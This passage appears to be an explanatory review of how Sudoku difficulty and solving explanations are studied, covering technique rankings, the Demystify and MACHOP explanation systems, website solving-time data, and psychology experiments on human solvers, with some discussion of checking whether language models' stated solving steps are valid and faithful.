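|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 7} | {2, 7} | {2, 5} | {5, 8, 9} | {8, 9} | **1** | **3** | **4** | **6** |

The cell r5c3 must be 5. A model might give any of these reasons:

- 2 is already in the row.
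- 5 fits nowhere else in the row.
- r5c1 and r5c2 must hold the 2 and the 7, which leaves only 5 for r5c3.
- If r5c3 were 2, r5c1 and r5c2 would both have to be 7.

All four arrive at the right digit. The claim that 2 is already in the row is false. The claim that 5 fits nowhere else is also false, because 5 is still a candidate in r5c4, but one more step would make it true. The digits 8 and 9 fit only in r5c4 and r5c5, so they form a hidden pair, which removes 5 from r5c4 and leaves it no other place to go.

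The naked pair and the trial of the 2 are both valid, and both rely on the fact that two cells in the same row cannot both be 7.

Each of the two useful removals in this row also has two names, one "naked" and one "hidden". Sudoku of the Day assigns the points shown to the first use of each technique.

| Pattern | Removes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Naked pair {2, 7} in r5c1 and r5c2 | 2 from r5c3 | 750 |
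| Hidden triple {5, 8, 9} in r5c3, r5c4 and r5c5 | 2 from r5c3 | 2,400 |
| Hidden pair {8, 9} in r5c4 and r5c5 | 5 from r5c4 | 1,500 |
| Naked triple {2, 5, 7} in r5c1, r5c2 and r5c3 | 5 from r5c4 | 2,000 |

Comparing which candidates each step removes, and which facts justify removing them, is a better way to check a model's steps against a human solution than comparing names or scores.

One can find which facts the 5 in r5c3 depends on by putting candidates back and checking whether the cell could then hold another digit. For example, if r5c1 could also be 8, the missing digits could go in as 8, 7, 2, 5, 9, which puts a 2 in r5c3. The 5 depends on r5c1 and r5c2 having only 2 and 7 as candidates, and on r5c3 not having 8 or 9. The candidates of r5c4 and r5c5 make no difference. Every valid explanation that stays within the row must use these facts in some form, even the hidden triple, which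 seems to be about r5c4 and r5c5. In a full puzzle, there may also be a route that avoids them, for instance if r5c3 is the only place for a 5 in column 3.

### A test that explanations can fail but not pass

Singles make no progress in this row because every empty cell has at least two candidates and every missing digit has at least two possible places. If singles make no progress in the rest of the grid either, no explanation that uses only singles can justify the 5.

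A general test is to apply naked and hidden singles until they run out. If any cells are still open, no other order of singles would have filled them. Any complete solution that a model presents as using only singles must then contain at least one step that is false or incomplete.

The stuck grid also helps locate the fault. Correct singles never remove a candidate that is still on that grid, so the first step that removes one is faulty. Earlier steps may have faults too, such as a false reason for a digit that singles do force. The same test works for harder techniques in the ranking, for example on an explanation that claims to use nothing harder than pairs.

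How often this check applies depends on the puzzles. In a random sample of 10,000 puzzles with no superfluous givens, Berthier's program solved 4,247 with singles alone and 5,382 when it could also use locked candidates. A complete explanation that uses only singles must therefore be faulty for more than half of these puzzles. Berthier later warned that unbiased samples of such puzzles are very hard to obtain, so another generator could give different proportions.

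Another test, for puzzles with no superfluous givens, is whether the explanation uses every given. Removing any given from such a puzzle creates at least one more solution, so an argument that never uses that given cannot establish the original solution. For example, if the 4 in r5c8 is a given and a supposedly complete explanation never relies on it, the explanation must have a gap. The exception is an explanation that uses a uniqueness technique, because the assumption of a single solution already depends on all the givens.

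An explanation that passes these tests may still be invalid. For example, a model can call every step a single on a puzzle that singles solve, but get half of the reasons wrong. Even a valid explanation may not be faithful, because the required level shows only that a route through singles exists. The model may have found the solution by search or remembered it from its training data.

Failing the test is stronger evidence about faithfulness than passing it. If the finished grid is correct but the stated steps could not have produced it, the model probably used something that the explanation omits, perhaps search, memory or another deduction. A model could also follow faulty steps and reach the right digits by luck, but that becomes very unlikely when dozens of cells depend on those steps. The test does not show what the model did instead.

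### Explanations without a list of techniques

A solver program can also justify a step without knowing any techniques. It assumes that the conclusion is false and looks for the rules that this assumption breaks. If r5c3 is not 5, it must be 2, and then these three constraints cannot all hold:

- r5c1 and r5c3 cannot both be 2.
- r5c2 and r5c3 cannot both be 2.
- r5c1 and r5c2 cannot both be 7.

The constraints behind the naked pair form a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold, but can once any one of them is dropped. The hidden triple is another such subset, made up of the rules that row 5 must contain a 5, an 8 and a 9. If r5c3 is 2, only r5c4 and r5c5 are left for these three digits, so r5c3 cannot be 2. Both subsets depend on the same facts about the candidates, but they have no constraint in common, so none of these rules is indispensable to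 the conclusion.

The program Demystify builds whole solutions in this way. Espasa, Gent and colleagues (2021), in *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles*, describe its procedure:

1. Translate the rules of the puzzle into a logical formula, with a switch that turns each constraint on or off.
2. For each open candidate, assume the opposite of what is true in the solution, and look for small minimal unsatisfiable subsets.
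3. Choose the best subset and show its constraints to the user as English sentences.
4. Make every deduction that follows from that subset, then return to step 2 until the puzzle is solved.

The best subset is the one with the fewest constraints. Demystify breaks ties first by how few candidates the constraints mention and then by how many candidates the subset removes. When a single constraint is enough, Demystify makes all such deductions at once, often 30 or 40 of them at the start of a Sudoku.

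The number of constraints a step needs depends on what counts as one constraint. If "the cells of row 5 are all different" were a single constraint, every naked or hidden set in that row would need only one constraint, and a hidden quad would look as easy as a hidden single. Espasa and colleagues therefore split it into small constraints that each involve two cells and one digit. A hidden single, which people find easy, then needed an extremely large subset of these, so they added constraints of the form "row 5 must contain a 5". Demystify doesn't need a list of techniques, but its constraints still depend on a judgment about what people find easy.

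In the worked row, removing 5 from r5c4 needs only two of these constraints, that row 5 contains an 8 and that it contains a 9. If r5c4 were 5, both would have to go in r5c5. Going by this row alone, Demystify would choose the hidden pair, which uses two constraints, over the naked pair, which uses three. Sudoku of the Day follows the usual rankings and puts them the other way round.

Finding the smallest subset of constraints that contradict each other is computationally hard, so Demystify searches partly at random. It discards a random share of the constraints and checks whether the rest still contradict each other. If it discards a quarter, a subset of 5 constraints remains intact with probability (3/4)⁵, or about 24%, and a subset of 15 with probability (3/4)¹⁵, or about 1.3%. (The paper gives 0.32% for the larger subset, which is the figure for 20 constraints.) Small subsets are therefore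 easier to find. The program then tests the remaining constraints one by one and drops any that aren't needed for the contradiction.

Espasa and colleagues tried this on six *Los Angeles Times* Sudokus that could not be solved with one-constraint steps alone. The method took 49 minutes of processor time, compared with 92 minutes for a version without the random discards. At the harder points in these puzzles, the program found 312 different smallest subsets for 124 candidates. Even the simplest available deductions had, on average, two or three equally short explanations.

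A solver can check a model's stated reason by the same principle. It takes only the facts and rules that the model cites, adds the opposite of the conclusion, and looks for a solution that satisfies them all. If no such solution exists, the reason is sufficient. Suppose a model writes that r5c3 is 5 because it can only be 2 or 5 and r5c1 can only be 2 or 7. The solver might return 7, 5, 2, 8, 9 for the five open cells, which fits both facts but puts a 2 in r5c3. This counterexample shows that the reason omits the candidates of r5c2. Turning a model's prose into facts that a solver can use is a separate problem.

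### How well small explanations match human ones

Espasa and colleagues compared the program Demystify with published solving guides. For each step in a guide, they gave the program one of the guide's conclusions and asked for the smallest set of constraints that proved it. They counted a match if the guide used the same constraints. Demystify matched 20 of 29 examples of basic and tough Sudoku techniques from SudokuWiki, and 12 of 29 diabolical ones. The researchers left out unique rectangles because Demystify does not assume that a puzzle has only one solution. For other puzzles, the average match rate was 93%.

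Some mismatches in Sudoku don't count against Demystify. Where a guide demonstrated a naked or hidden triple, the program sometimes found a pointing pair, which some guides rank as easier. Some diabolical examples involved as many as 56 constraints. The program often found a similar and sometimes smaller argument, but the researchers accepted only exact matches.

These results suggest that experts often give the smallest available explanation for a conclusion. The results don't show that a person would look for the same conclusion next, because the researchers supplied the conclusions. Guides also record how experts teach, which may differ from how they solve puzzles.

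The researchers also compared Demystify's complete solution of a "Miracle Sudoku" with that of the expert solver Simon Anthony, who works through the puzzle in a YouTube video. In this variant, cells a king's or knight's move apart must differ, and neighbouring cells cannot hold consecutive digits. Demystify's solution had 49 steps that needed more than one constraint, and each of them needed three or four. Demystify and Anthony both used what he called dominoes. If one of two neighbouring cells must be 4, for example, neither can be 3 or 5. Demystify also used a three-cell version that Anthony never did. At four points in a second, harder puzzle, the program had to choose between several subsets of five constraints, and its choices were harder to explain than the human solver's. The agreement is impressive because the program started with no techniques for this variant, but it rests on only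 two puzzles.

A list of constraints also doesn't show the order in which to consider them, which becomes a problem when the list is long. Dumez, Vandevelde and Vennekens, in *Step-wise Explanations of Sudokus using IDP*, encountered this with a similar tool. They used the method of ZebraTutor, a program for explaining logic grid puzzles. At each step, the method computes a minimal unsatisfiable subset for every possible next deduction and presents the one with the lowest score. They scored each subset by a weighted sum of the number of cells and the number of constraints in it.

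The tool explained easy steps well, but its explanations of hard steps were difficult to understand. Dumez and colleagues tried replacing each explanation with eight smaller ones, one for each digit that the cell could not hold. This made the explanations of easy steps repetitive. It didn't help with the hard steps, because one of the eight explanations was almost identical to the original.

The tool was also slow. A single subset could take a couple of minutes, and a whole puzzle could take a week. One reason is that the tool searched separately for each empty cell at every step, so a puzzle with 56 empty cells needed 56 searches for the first step, 55 for the next, and 1,596 in total. *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2021), where CSPs are constraint satisfaction problems, replaces the searches at each step with a single search, across all remaining cells,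 for the subset rated easiest. That would reduce the total to 56, although each search is harder. An extended version, *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization (extended algorithms and examples)* (2023), reports explaining a logic grid puzzle about pasta in under five minutes.

### Learning which explanations people prefer

Even with a faster search, someone has to choose the cost function, and using size can mislead. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a grid on which r7c7 must be 6. One explanation uses eight filled cells and one rule: the other eight digits are already in r7c7's box. Another uses four filled cells and three rules: row 7 needs a 6, the other two boxes it crosses already have theirs, and its two other cells in r7c7's box are full. The row explanation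 is smaller, but the researchers consider the box explanation easier to understand, and most readers would probably agree.

Instead of choosing a cost function themselves, the researchers learned one from each user's choices. They described every Sudoku explanation by 12 features, such as the number of filled cells in the same row, column or box as the target, or the number of rules about other boxes. The cost is a weighted sum of these features. The program shows the user two explanations, and if the user prefers one, it adjusts the weight of each feature:

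new weight = old weight + η × (value in rejected explanation − value in chosen explanation)

The constant η controls the size of the adjustments. Suppose a user prefers the box explanation for r7c7. It uses eight filled cells that share a unit with r7c7, while the row explanation uses two, so the weight for such cells falls by 6η. The row explanation uses two rules about other boxes, and the box explanation uses none, so the weight for those rules rises by 2η. The filled cells have a larger effect only because there are more of them. To correct for this, Foschini and colleagues divide each feature by the larger of its values in the two explanations, which changes the adjustments to −0.75η and +η.

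The choice of pairs matters too. An existing method, the Choice Perceptron, often showed users an explanation alongside another that was no better in any respect, so their answers were easy to predict. The new method, called MACHOP, requires the second explanation to beat the first on at least one feature. It also favours pairs that differ in features that seem important to the user or that earlier pairs have rarely tested. It gives each feature a priority of

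q + 2√(log *n* / *N*)

where *n* is the number of pairs so far, *N* is the number in which the feature differed, and *q* is the share of those *N* pairs in which the user chose the explanation with the lower value.

For example, suppose one feature has differed in 25 of the first 30 pairs, and the user chose the lower value in 20 of those 25. Its priority is 0.8 + 0.74, or about 1.5. A feature that has differed in only three pairs, with the lower value chosen once, gets 0.33 + 2.13, or about 2.5, so the program will test it sooner.

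The researchers first tried MACHOP and the Choice Perceptron on simulated users with known preferences. After 100 pairs, the Sudoku explanations that MACHOP selected were on average 40% worse than the best available by the user's own standards, and those that the Choice Perceptron selected were 200% worse.

They then ran a study with 30 people, who each answered up to 50 questions per method. To test the learned preferences, the researchers asked participants to choose between the learned explanation and the smallest one at each of the 56 steps of a new Sudoku. After 10 training pairs, participants chose the smallest explanation 52.2% of the time and MACHOP's 25.2% of the time. They chose MACHOP's 70.7% of the time after 30 pairs and 72.6% after 50, when they chose the smallest 13.2% of the time. They chose the Choice Perceptron's explanations 44.8% of the time after 30 pairs and 38.8% after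 50.

This is good evidence that people don't simply prefer the smallest explanation, at least on the one puzzle the study used for testing. Individual results also varied widely around the averages. After 30 pairs, one participant chose MACHOP's explanations only 30% of the time and another 91%. Some of this variation may be because the method learned some people's preferences better than others', but it is also a reason to be cautious about using a single cost function for everyone.

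The study measured which explanations participants preferred, not whether they understood those explanations better or could use the same reasoning on another grid. It also does not show which steps participants would have found themselves, because they compared finished explanations without having to solve the puzzle.

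## Records of thousands of human solves

If technique rankings describe human effort, a puzzle that needs an X-wing should usually take people longer than one that needs only singles. Puzzle websites have the data to test this because they record solving times, and some also store every digit a visitor enters. Pelánek obtained such records for roughly a million solves from three sites and compared them with several difficulty ratings and a simple simulation of a human solver.

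### The three websites

Most of Pelánek's data came from two sites. The fed-sudoku.eu data covered 1,089 puzzles from 2008, with an average of 131 solvers each, and included every solver's login and total time. The sudoku.org.uk data covered 1,331 daily puzzles from 2006 to 2009, with an average of 1,307 solvers each, but included only the number of solvers and their mean time. Solvers took 8 minutes on average on fed-sudoku.eu and 23 minutes on sudoku.org.uk, probably because the first site attracted more experienced players and the second had harder puzzles. A third site, czech-sudoku.com, recorded each digit entered and when. Pelánek analysed these records for about 60 users and 15 puzzles.

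Pelánek used the mean solving time as the measure of a puzzle's difficulty. Nobody supervised the solvers, so some of them presumably took phone calls or made tea with the clock running, and a few very long times can distort a mean. To see whether this mattered, Pelánek calculated three alternatives for fed-sudoku.eu: the median time, the median among people who had solved more than 900 puzzles, and the mean after dividing each time by that user's own average. All of these measures had correlations above 0.93 with one another. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 means no such relationship, and a negative value means that one falls as the other rises.)

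Solvers also got faster with practice, which could make later puzzles look easier than they were. On sudoku.org.uk, the correlation between a puzzle's date and its mean solving time was −0.30, mostly because of improvement in the first two years. Pelánek therefore dropped the first 600 days, leaving 731 puzzles. On fed-sudoku.eu, the correlation was only −0.10.

These checks support the averages, but they don't account for people who gave up, because they have no recorded solving time. If many visitors abandon the hardest puzzles, the mean times for those puzzles come from the more capable solvers and understate how hard the puzzles are.

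### A simulated solver that knows only singles

Pelánek's simulated solver knows two techniques, naked and hidden singles, and treats them as equally easy. It works as follows:

1. If any singles are available, fill in one of them at random and repeat.
2. If there are none, go through the empty cells. For each wrong candidate in a cell, place it and follow randomly chosen singles until they lead to a contradiction, counting the steps.
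3. Add up the counts for all the wrong candidates in the cell. This total is the cell's refutation score. If singles cannot refute one of the candidates, the score is infinite.
4. Fill in the cell with the lowest score and return to step 1.

The row from the previous section, where singles make no progress, is an example. Its open cells are r5c1 {2, 7}, r5c2 {2, 7}, r5c3 {2, 5}, r5c4 {5, 8, 9} and r5c5 {8, 9}. To fill r5c3, the solver has to refute the 2. If it places the 2, r5c1 must be 7, and then r5c2 has no candidates left. This refutation takes one step, so r5c3 has a refutation score of 1. In r5c4, the row alone lets the solver refute the 5 but not choose between 8 and 9, so the score is infinite unless other cells in the grid rule one out. The solver therefore puts a 5 in r5c3, as a person using the naked pair would, although it has no rule for pairs.

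On a full grid, the solver might fill several singles elsewhere before it reaches the contradiction in row 5, so the score varies between runs. Pelánek averaged the results of 30 runs. A program could find the shortest refutation instead, but that would take much more computation, and people don't search that systematically.

Many advanced techniques are shortcuts for search, so the length of the search roughly indicates how hard the shortcut is. The score therefore avoids the difficulty points that most rankings assign by hand. It assumes that solvers never make mistakes and always prefer a simple step to a difficult one. Pelánek knew of no scientific research supporting the assumptions about how people solve, only popular puzzle books, and took the model's accurate predictions as indirect evidence for them.

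### Which ratings predict solving time

The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with mean solving time. Fowler's rating comes from another Sudoku program, which applies a complicated formula to the number of times it uses each technique. For the measures with fitted weights, Pelánek chose the weights using half of the puzzles and tested them on the other half.

| Measure | fed-sudoku.eu | sudoku.org.uk |
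|---|---|---|
| Steps in a backtracking search | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Number of givens | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Number of steps open at once | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Total refutation score | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Fowler's rating | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Explainer rating | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Uses of each Explainer technique, fitted weights | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Refutation score and open steps, fitted weights | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Refutation score, open steps, Fowler's and Explainer ratings, fitted weights | 0.84 | 0.95 |

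The number of steps taken by backtracking, a systematic cell-by-cell search, predicts human solving times even less well than the number of givens. The Explainer rating, which is based on the hardest technique used, predicts them much better, so technique rankings do reflect human effort to some extent. The rating accounts for about half of the variation in mean times on fed-sudoku.eu and three quarters on sudoku.org.uk (the squares of the correlations, 0.70 and 0.86).

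The exact scores seem to matter less than you would expect from the arguments about them. Fowler's program uses different values and a different formula from Sudoku Explainer's but predicts human times about as well. Fitting the weights to human times improved the predictions on one site and made no difference on the other.

More surprisingly, named techniques such as pairs, wings and fish don't matter much either. The refutation score, which uses only singles and trial and error, predicts solving times nearly as well as the Explainer rating on both sites. So when a ranking of techniques predicts solving times well, that is only weak evidence that people use those techniques.

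The puzzles on sudoku.org.uk vary more in difficulty, which makes them easier to rank, so the site's higher correlations don't mean that the ratings suit its visitors better. Pelánek warns against comparing correlations across sites for this reason. Even the 0.95 correlation is based on averages over more than a thousand people, so we shouldn't expect to predict one person's time on one puzzle as accurately.

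### How many steps are open at once

A puzzle that needs only singles can still take a long time to solve. Suppose one such puzzle has ten cells that a solver could fill immediately, and another has only two. The solver will probably find one of the ten quickly, but may have to search most of the second grid to find one of the two.

To measure this, Pelánek counted the singles available to the simulated solver at each step and averaged the counts over the early part of the solution. Averaging over the first 20 to 30 steps worked best. Including later steps adds little because nearly every puzzle has many available moves by then. Averaging over only the first 5 steps lowered the correlations to 0.42 and 0.31.

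*Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles by a Computational Model* (Pelánek, 2011) reports separate results for puzzles that can be solved using only singles. Some of these puzzles took people more than twice as long as others.

| Measure, singles-only puzzles | fed-sudoku.eu | sudoku.org.uk |
|---|---|---|
| Number of givens | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Fowler's rating | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Explainer rating | 0.55 | 0.28 |
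| Number of steps open at once | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The Explainer rating does poorly here because it has little room to vary. The program scores a naked single at 2.3, so a puzzle that singles can solve should be rated no higher. Adding up points doesn't necessarily help, because Sudoku of the Day's point values give a singles-only puzzle 100 points for each empty cell, however hard those cells are to find. SudokuWiki's new scheme may do better because it adds points once for each batch of singles, so a puzzle with many open steps needs fewer batches and gets a lower total.

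Difficulty therefore depends at least on how hard each step is and how many steps are available at each point. A written explanation normally shows only the steps the solver took. Two explanations could each list 50 hidden singles, even if one puzzle offered a dozen choices at most points and the other only one or two. A researcher has to go back to the grids and count the alternatives to find that difference.

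### The order in which people fill cells

Pelánek used the records from czech-sudoku.com to test the simulated solver in more detail than total solving time allows, by comparing the order in which it filled the cells with the order in which people did. Between 10 and 60 people had solved each of the 15 puzzles, which ranged from very easy to very difficult. Pelánek calculated each cell's average position in the human solutions and in 30 runs of the simulation. For most puzzles, the correlation between these averages was 0.85 to 0.95.

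The predictions were best for puzzles of intermediate difficulty. In very easy puzzles, so many cells can be filled at once that people take different routes, and no single order describes them all. In very hard puzzles, singles run out and the simulation relies on refutation scores, which are only a rough substitute for whatever people do at that point. In three puzzles that Pelánek chose as representative, the correlations were 0.84 for the easy one, 0.94 for the medium one and 0.86 for the hard one.

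The result is impressive for such a simple model, but it doesn't show that people reason as the model does. Pelánek got predictions almost as good from a measure that doesn't imitate reasoning. The rules of Sudoku amount to 810 statements that two particular cells must differ. Pelánek repeatedly removed 45 of these at random, which usually leaves a puzzle with several solutions, and checked which cells had the same digit in all of them. People tend to fill a cell earlier if it keeps its digit in a larger share of these trials. For a few puzzles, this "fixedness" predicted the order better than the simulated solver did. It seems that some cells are more tightly constrained than others, and any sensible method will tend to reach them first.

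Likewise, if a language model's explanation fills the cells in a typically human order, the order may come from the puzzle rather than from human-like reasoning. Pelánek suggests using fill orders to catch cheats in online competitions, since someone who repeatedly fills cells in an unlikely order may be copying from a computer solver. An odd order might similarly suggest that a model wrote its explanation after finding the answer another way, but people can fill cells in odd orders too.

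Lynch, Jefferson and Hinrichs (2020) watched 31 people solve puzzles on paper for *Considering the Person in the Puzzle*. One puzzle had a single expected starting point, according to SudokuWiki's solver, but only 1 of the 21 people who tried it started there. Another had three, and 12 of 13 people chose the same one. A program that picks at random among the easiest steps would be wrong in both cases, because people left the expected route in the first puzzle and agreed much more often than chance would predict in the second.

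### Difficulty labels from five websites

Eisenkolb-Vaithyanathan (2025), in *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty*, gave a simulated solver more techniques but did not test it against human times. The study used 1,320 puzzles from five websites, 60 from each of their 22 difficulty levels. The solver knows naked singles, hidden singles, naked pairs and X-wings, and combines them with trial and error:

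1. Place a random candidate in a random empty cell.
2. Apply the four techniques, in order of difficulty, over and over until they make no more progress.
3. If a cell has no candidates left, withdraw the guess and eliminate that candidate. If the puzzle is still unsolved but there is no contradiction, keep the guess and make another.

A cycle is one pass through the four techniques, and a puzzle's score is the average number of cycles over 50 runs. The solver starts with a guess even when a single is available, which few people would do. Eisenkolb-Vaithyanathan instead advises beginners to try all four techniques before guessing.

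On four of the sites, puzzles with harder labels tended to have higher scores. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of two lists, was 0.89 for Sudoku of the Day, 0.84 for both the *New York Times* and sudoku.org.uk, and 0.70 for Sudoku of the Day UK. On the fifth site, Extreme Sudoku, the correlation was practically zero. The average scores for its five levels, which run from Evil to Extreme, were all between about 7 and 8. On that site, 81% of puzzles had their givens in exactly the same cells as a puzzle from another level, compared with about 0.6% on the other sites.

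Difficulty labels are also inconsistent between sites. Singles alone solved 42% of the Hard puzzles on Sudoku of the Day UK, but none of the *New York Times*'s Medium ones. Eisenkolb-Vaithyanathan also scored 100 puzzles by the Japanese publisher Nikoli that researchers use to test language models. Of these, 53 fell within the range of the easiest third of the website puzzles, so a model's success on that set is weaker evidence that it can use hard techniques than the number of puzzles might suggest.

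Eisenkolb-Vaithyanathan chose labels over solving times because people take breaks and improve with practice. Both problems are real, but Pelánek tested for them and found ways to limit their effect. The more basic weakness of labels is that most of them come from programs too, so a high correlation may only show that two programs share the same assumptions. When the programs differ, as on Extreme Sudoku, the labels can't show which is closer to what people find hard.

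### Other studies with human data

*Rating Logic Puzzle Difficulty Automatically in a Human Perspective* (2012) gives some support to Pelánek's results for Sudoku. It found that ranking Sudokus by criteria meant for most logic puzzles gave an order similar to ranking them by average solving time. More recent studies have mostly looked at other puzzles.

*Evaluating SAT Solver Metrics as Predictors of Human-Perceived Nonogram Difficulty* (He, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 67 students each attempted three of six nonograms. The researchers chose the puzzles by how many contradictions a standard logic solver ran into while searching for the solution. That number had a rank correlation of exactly zero with how difficult the students found the puzzles, and it didn't predict their solving times, pauses, errors or use of hints either. Six puzzles are too few to rule out even a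 fairly strong relationship, but the result fits the weak correlations for backtracking in Sudoku. Students tended to rate the puzzles as easier if they mentioned chains of deductions and harder if they mentioned guessing.

However, the amount of work a program does to solve a puzzle can track how hard people find it. In *Procedurally Puzzling*, Shyne, Facey and Cooper (2024) found that people perceived logic grid puzzles as harder when a solver program had to loop through its algorithm more times.

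He and colleagues also question whether solving time is the same as perceived difficulty, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable. The two can differ when a solver has a sudden insight. Someone may stare at a grid for ten minutes, spot the key step, and then feel that the puzzle was easy.

Puzzles that take people more effort may not always take language models more effort. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people's response times with the number of tokens that models used for reasoning. Within a family of puzzles, the average correlations between the two were 0.59 to 0.72, about as high as those between different models. But across all families together, the correlation was negative. Arithmetic puzzles were the hardest for people and the easiest for every model. If Sudoku follows the pattern found within families, puzzles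 that take people longer should also tend to produce longer reasoning, but this would not mean that people and models were using the same techniques.

### What the records leave out

Even the most detailed website records contain only the digits people entered and when they entered them, so they don't show whether a solver used a pair, wing or fish. In the worked row, solvers who used the naked pair, the hidden pair or a trial of the 2 would all leave the same record, a 5 in r5c3 and the time of entry. A long pause before the entry might mean that the step was difficult or that the solver was looking elsewhere on the grid.

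Averaging many solves can hide the order in which individuals worked. If half of the solvers start at the top of a grid and half start at the bottom, the average puts both ends somewhere in the middle of the sequence, an order that nobody followed. A model's explanation could therefore differ greatly from the average and still closely resemble what some people do.

Recordings of people explaining their moves would fill some of these gaps. Sakana AI (2025), a company that released a set of difficult Sudoku variants for testing models, worked with the YouTube channel Cracking the Cryptic to provide thousands of hours of recordings in which expert solvers talk through their deductions as they make them. These recordings can show which technique a solver had in mind and what they tried without success. But the collection is meant for training AI models, and a model trained on it could learn to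 describe a puzzle the way an expert does, whether or not it had solved the puzzle that way.

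## Laboratory studies of how people solve and describe their solving

Website records show when solvers entered each digit, but not why. To find out, psychologists have asked people to justify each digit or think aloud as they solve, and have timed them on single deductions. These experiments can show whether people use the techniques that players have ranked. They also show how accurately people describe their own solving, which matters if those descriptions are used as a standard for judging a model's explanations.

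### Seven tactics behind two kinds of single

In *The psychological puzzle of Sudoku* (2008), Lee, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird proposed that beginners first teach themselves seven simple tactics, each of which uses digits already on the grid to place a new one. Three are exclusion tactics, in which the solver picks a cell and rules out eight digits for it. Four are inclusion tactics, in which the solver picks a digit and finds the only place left for it in a box. Players would call the results naked singles and hidden singles, respectively.

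Within each kind, the tactics differ in how many rows, columns and boxes the solver has to consider, which the researchers call relational complexity. On the earlier 4×4 grid, the naked single in r1c3 has a complexity of three because the solver has to check its row, column and box. The hidden single in r2c3 has a complexity of two because the solver needs only row 2 and the top-left box. On a full-sized grid, exclusion tactics use one to three units and inclusion tactics use two to five. The five-unit tactic uses a box and the two rows and two columns that rule out its other cells. Under the theory, tactics with more units should take longer and lead to more mistakes.

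The researchers wrote a program that solves puzzles without these tactics, by repeatedly removing candidates. If people do use the tactics, that is therefore a fact about how people solve puzzles rather than a logical necessity.

They used the same program to study why some puzzles are harder than others. It makes every deduction that the current grid allows, updates the grid, and repeats. Each round is a stage. In ten puzzles from each of four published difficulty grades, the average number of digits that the program could deduce per stage was:

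| Grade | Digits deducible per stage |
|---|---|
| Easy | 4.3 |
| Mild | 2.3 |
| Difficult | 1.8 |
| Fiendish | 1.3 |

This is close to Pelánek's count of the steps available at once, which predicted how long website visitors took to solve a puzzle. At many stages of a fiendish puzzle, the solver can't place a new digit and can only remove candidates.

### What beginners discover for themselves

In the first of their three experiments, Lee and colleagues gave ten students in Hong Kong a mild, a difficult and a fiendish Sudoku puzzle. None of the students had tried Sudoku before. They learned the rules but no tactics, had 15 minutes per puzzle, and wrote a justification for every digit they entered. One student wrote that a cell had to be 6 because 1, 2, 3 and 9 were in its row, 4, 5 and 8 in its column, and 7 in its box.

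The students placed only about two correct digits per puzzle, whatever its grade. Simple tactics accounted for 83% of their inferences, and 85% of those inferences used an exclusion tactic. Together, the students discovered six of the seven simple tactics, all but the inclusion tactic with five units. When they could either build on their latest digit or make an unrelated deduction, they built on it 87% of the time. Overall, 28% of their digits were wrong, but one student made no errors and another got three quarters wrong.

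The second experiment tested whether tactics with more units are harder. Eighteen Princeton students, also new to Sudoku, had four minutes to find the digit for one marked cell in each of nine problems.

| Tactic | Units | Correct | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 2 | 83% | 47.4 |
| Inclusion | 2 | 67% | 122.1 |
| Inclusion | 3 | 64% | 158.6 |
| Inclusion | 4 | 50% | 170.5 |
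| Inclusion | 5 | 58% | 165.0 |

The increase in time across the inclusion tactics was statistically reliable, but the fall in accuracy was not. The researchers suspect that the tactic with five units was slightly easier than expected because four copies of the same digit around one box are hard to miss. The results are also evidence against measuring complexity by the number of *digits* to consider, because that number falls as the number of units rises and would therefore predict the opposite trend.

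Rankings such as SudokuWiki's give every hidden single the same score, although these beginners took 40% longer to solve some than others. The difference between exclusion and inclusion was even larger, but it may have depended on how the researchers posed the problem.

### When singles run out

According to Lee and colleagues, harder puzzles require a change of strategy. Solvers have to record the candidates in each cell and use them to eliminate others, rather than look only for definite digits. The researchers assumed that people make this change when they get stuck, but had no evidence about when or how it happens.

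Their third experiment tested two techniques that rely on candidates, the naked pair and pointing. Twenty Hong Kong students, none of whom had played Sudoku before, each solved eight problems. Half of the students saw the relevant candidates printed in the cells, and the others had to work them out. The naked pair problems came in two versions, which differed in how many units the students needed to check to find the pair's candidates.

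| Technique | Candidates shown | Candidates not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Naked pair, fewer units | 85% correct, 91.7 s | 70% correct, 174.3 s |
| Naked pair, more units | 75% correct, 111.3 s | 30% correct, 258.9 s |
| Pointing | 50% correct, 184.8 s | 25% correct, 227.2 s |

Printing the candidates helped a great deal, especially with the naked pairs that involved more units. This fits HoDoKu's argument that the order of techniques depends on whether the solver can see the candidates.

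With candidates shown, the students found naked pairs easier than pointing, which reverses the usual order, including Sudoku of the Day's. Lee and colleagues attribute this to two cells with the same two candidates being easy to notice, whereas pointing requires the solver to spot one digit in two otherwise different lists. The experiment had only ten people per group and two problems of each type, so it doesn't settle the order for players in general, but it is one of the few direct tests of two neighbouring steps in the rankings.

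The students could also solve most of these problems with a sequence of three or more simple tactics. On the naked pairs problems, 16 students mostly used the pair and one mostly used simple tactics. On the pointing problems, six mostly used pointing, five mostly used simple tactics, and nine showed no preference. Even a problem designed to require a particular technique may not reveal whether people use it.

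### Changing the question changes which single is easier

Behrens (2024), in *Improving research methods for problem solving*, argues that experiments of this kind underestimated people's flexibility. If a researcher marks a cell and asks for its digit, the natural question is "What can go here?", which leads to naked singles. Behrens calls this cell-based reasoning. Someone who asks "Where can the 9 go?" uses digit-based, or number-based, reasoning and will find hidden singles.

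Behrens first asked 12 people to think aloud while filling one marked cell in each of about 60 puzzles. Nine of them started at least 68% of their puzzles with cell-based reasoning, working out which digits could go in the marked cell, although this was enough to solve only about a quarter of the puzzles. In 59% of all attempts, participants combined it with working out where a particular digit could go. For example, one participant went through the digits from 1 to 9, was left with 6 and 9, and then saw that the 9 could go nowhere else in the box, so the marked cell had to be 9. A solver program would record this as a hidden single and leave out how the participant had narrowed the digits to 6 and 9.

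Another participant preferred digit-based reasoning and got badly stuck on two puzzles that needed a naked single, which they called "a completely different system". After that, they switched without difficulty.

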